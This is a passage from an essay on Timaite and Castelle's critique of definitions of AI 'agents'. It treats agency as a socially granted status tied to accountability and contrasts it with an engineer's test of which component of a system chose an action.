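According to Timaite and Castelle, Smithers complained that loose use of "autonomous" had made it hard to tell autonomous agents from self-regulating ones. A thermostat regulates itself, but any observer can predict what it will do. His definition therefore excludes thermostats more decisively than most definitions from the 1990s do, and it shows no obvious influence from the Advice Taker.

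### Agency as a status that people grant

Timaite and Castelle also object to asking how much agency a system has. They argue that agency is a status people attribute to one another, and sometimes to things, along with expectations about who must answer for what, rather than a property inside a person or a machine. If so, it makes no sense to call AI systems "increasingly agentic". They quote the anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who wrote in 2001 that agency "is not a quantity that can be measured".

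Timaite and Castelle tested six definitions of agents from the 1990s, including those of Russell and Norvig, Wooldridge and Jennings, and Franklin and Graesser. They checked whether, under each definition, an agent could control its behaviour, compose that behaviour for a purpose, and anticipate how others would react. They also looked for three kinds of accountability: whether others could praise or blame the agent, whether it had a right to act, and whether it had obligations. All six definitions included control and composition. Only Castelfranchi's included anticipation, and only his included any kind of accountability, which was obligation. They chose a few influential definitions rather than a representative sample, but their result is consistent with most definitions of the period, which include little about who is accountable for an agent.

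They worry that a company can call its product an agent and let the blame for a failure fall on it. They suggest asking users whether they would blame or praise the program, whether they think it can truly answer for its actions, and whether they would give it a present and expect one in return. If these questions sound absurd, people have not yet granted the program agency in the full social sense. Governments can grant and withdraw a limited form of agency, as California has done with driverless cars.

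Much of this is right for the delegate sense, because nobody can tell from a program's code alone whether it is somebody's delegate. Anthropic also partly agrees about autonomy, which it describes as a characteristic of a deployment rather than a fixed property of a model.

An engineer can find out which part of a system selected an action, without deciding who is to blame for it, by changing one part at a time. If the engineer runs the same travel request many times with the same tools but a different model, and the program now tends to book the train instead of the taxi, the choice depended on the model. If changing the traveller's instructions has the same effect, the choice also depended on the instructions.

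Timaite and Castelle could answer that somebody must still decide what counts as a decision and who made it. A model made both judgements in Anthropic's count of planning and execution decisions, so the 70 and 20 per cent figures depend partly on how it attributed the decisions. The engineer's test needs less judgement of this kind because it compares bookings. But it cannot determine who owes the traveller a refund for a missed flight, which depends on contracts, insurers and courts.
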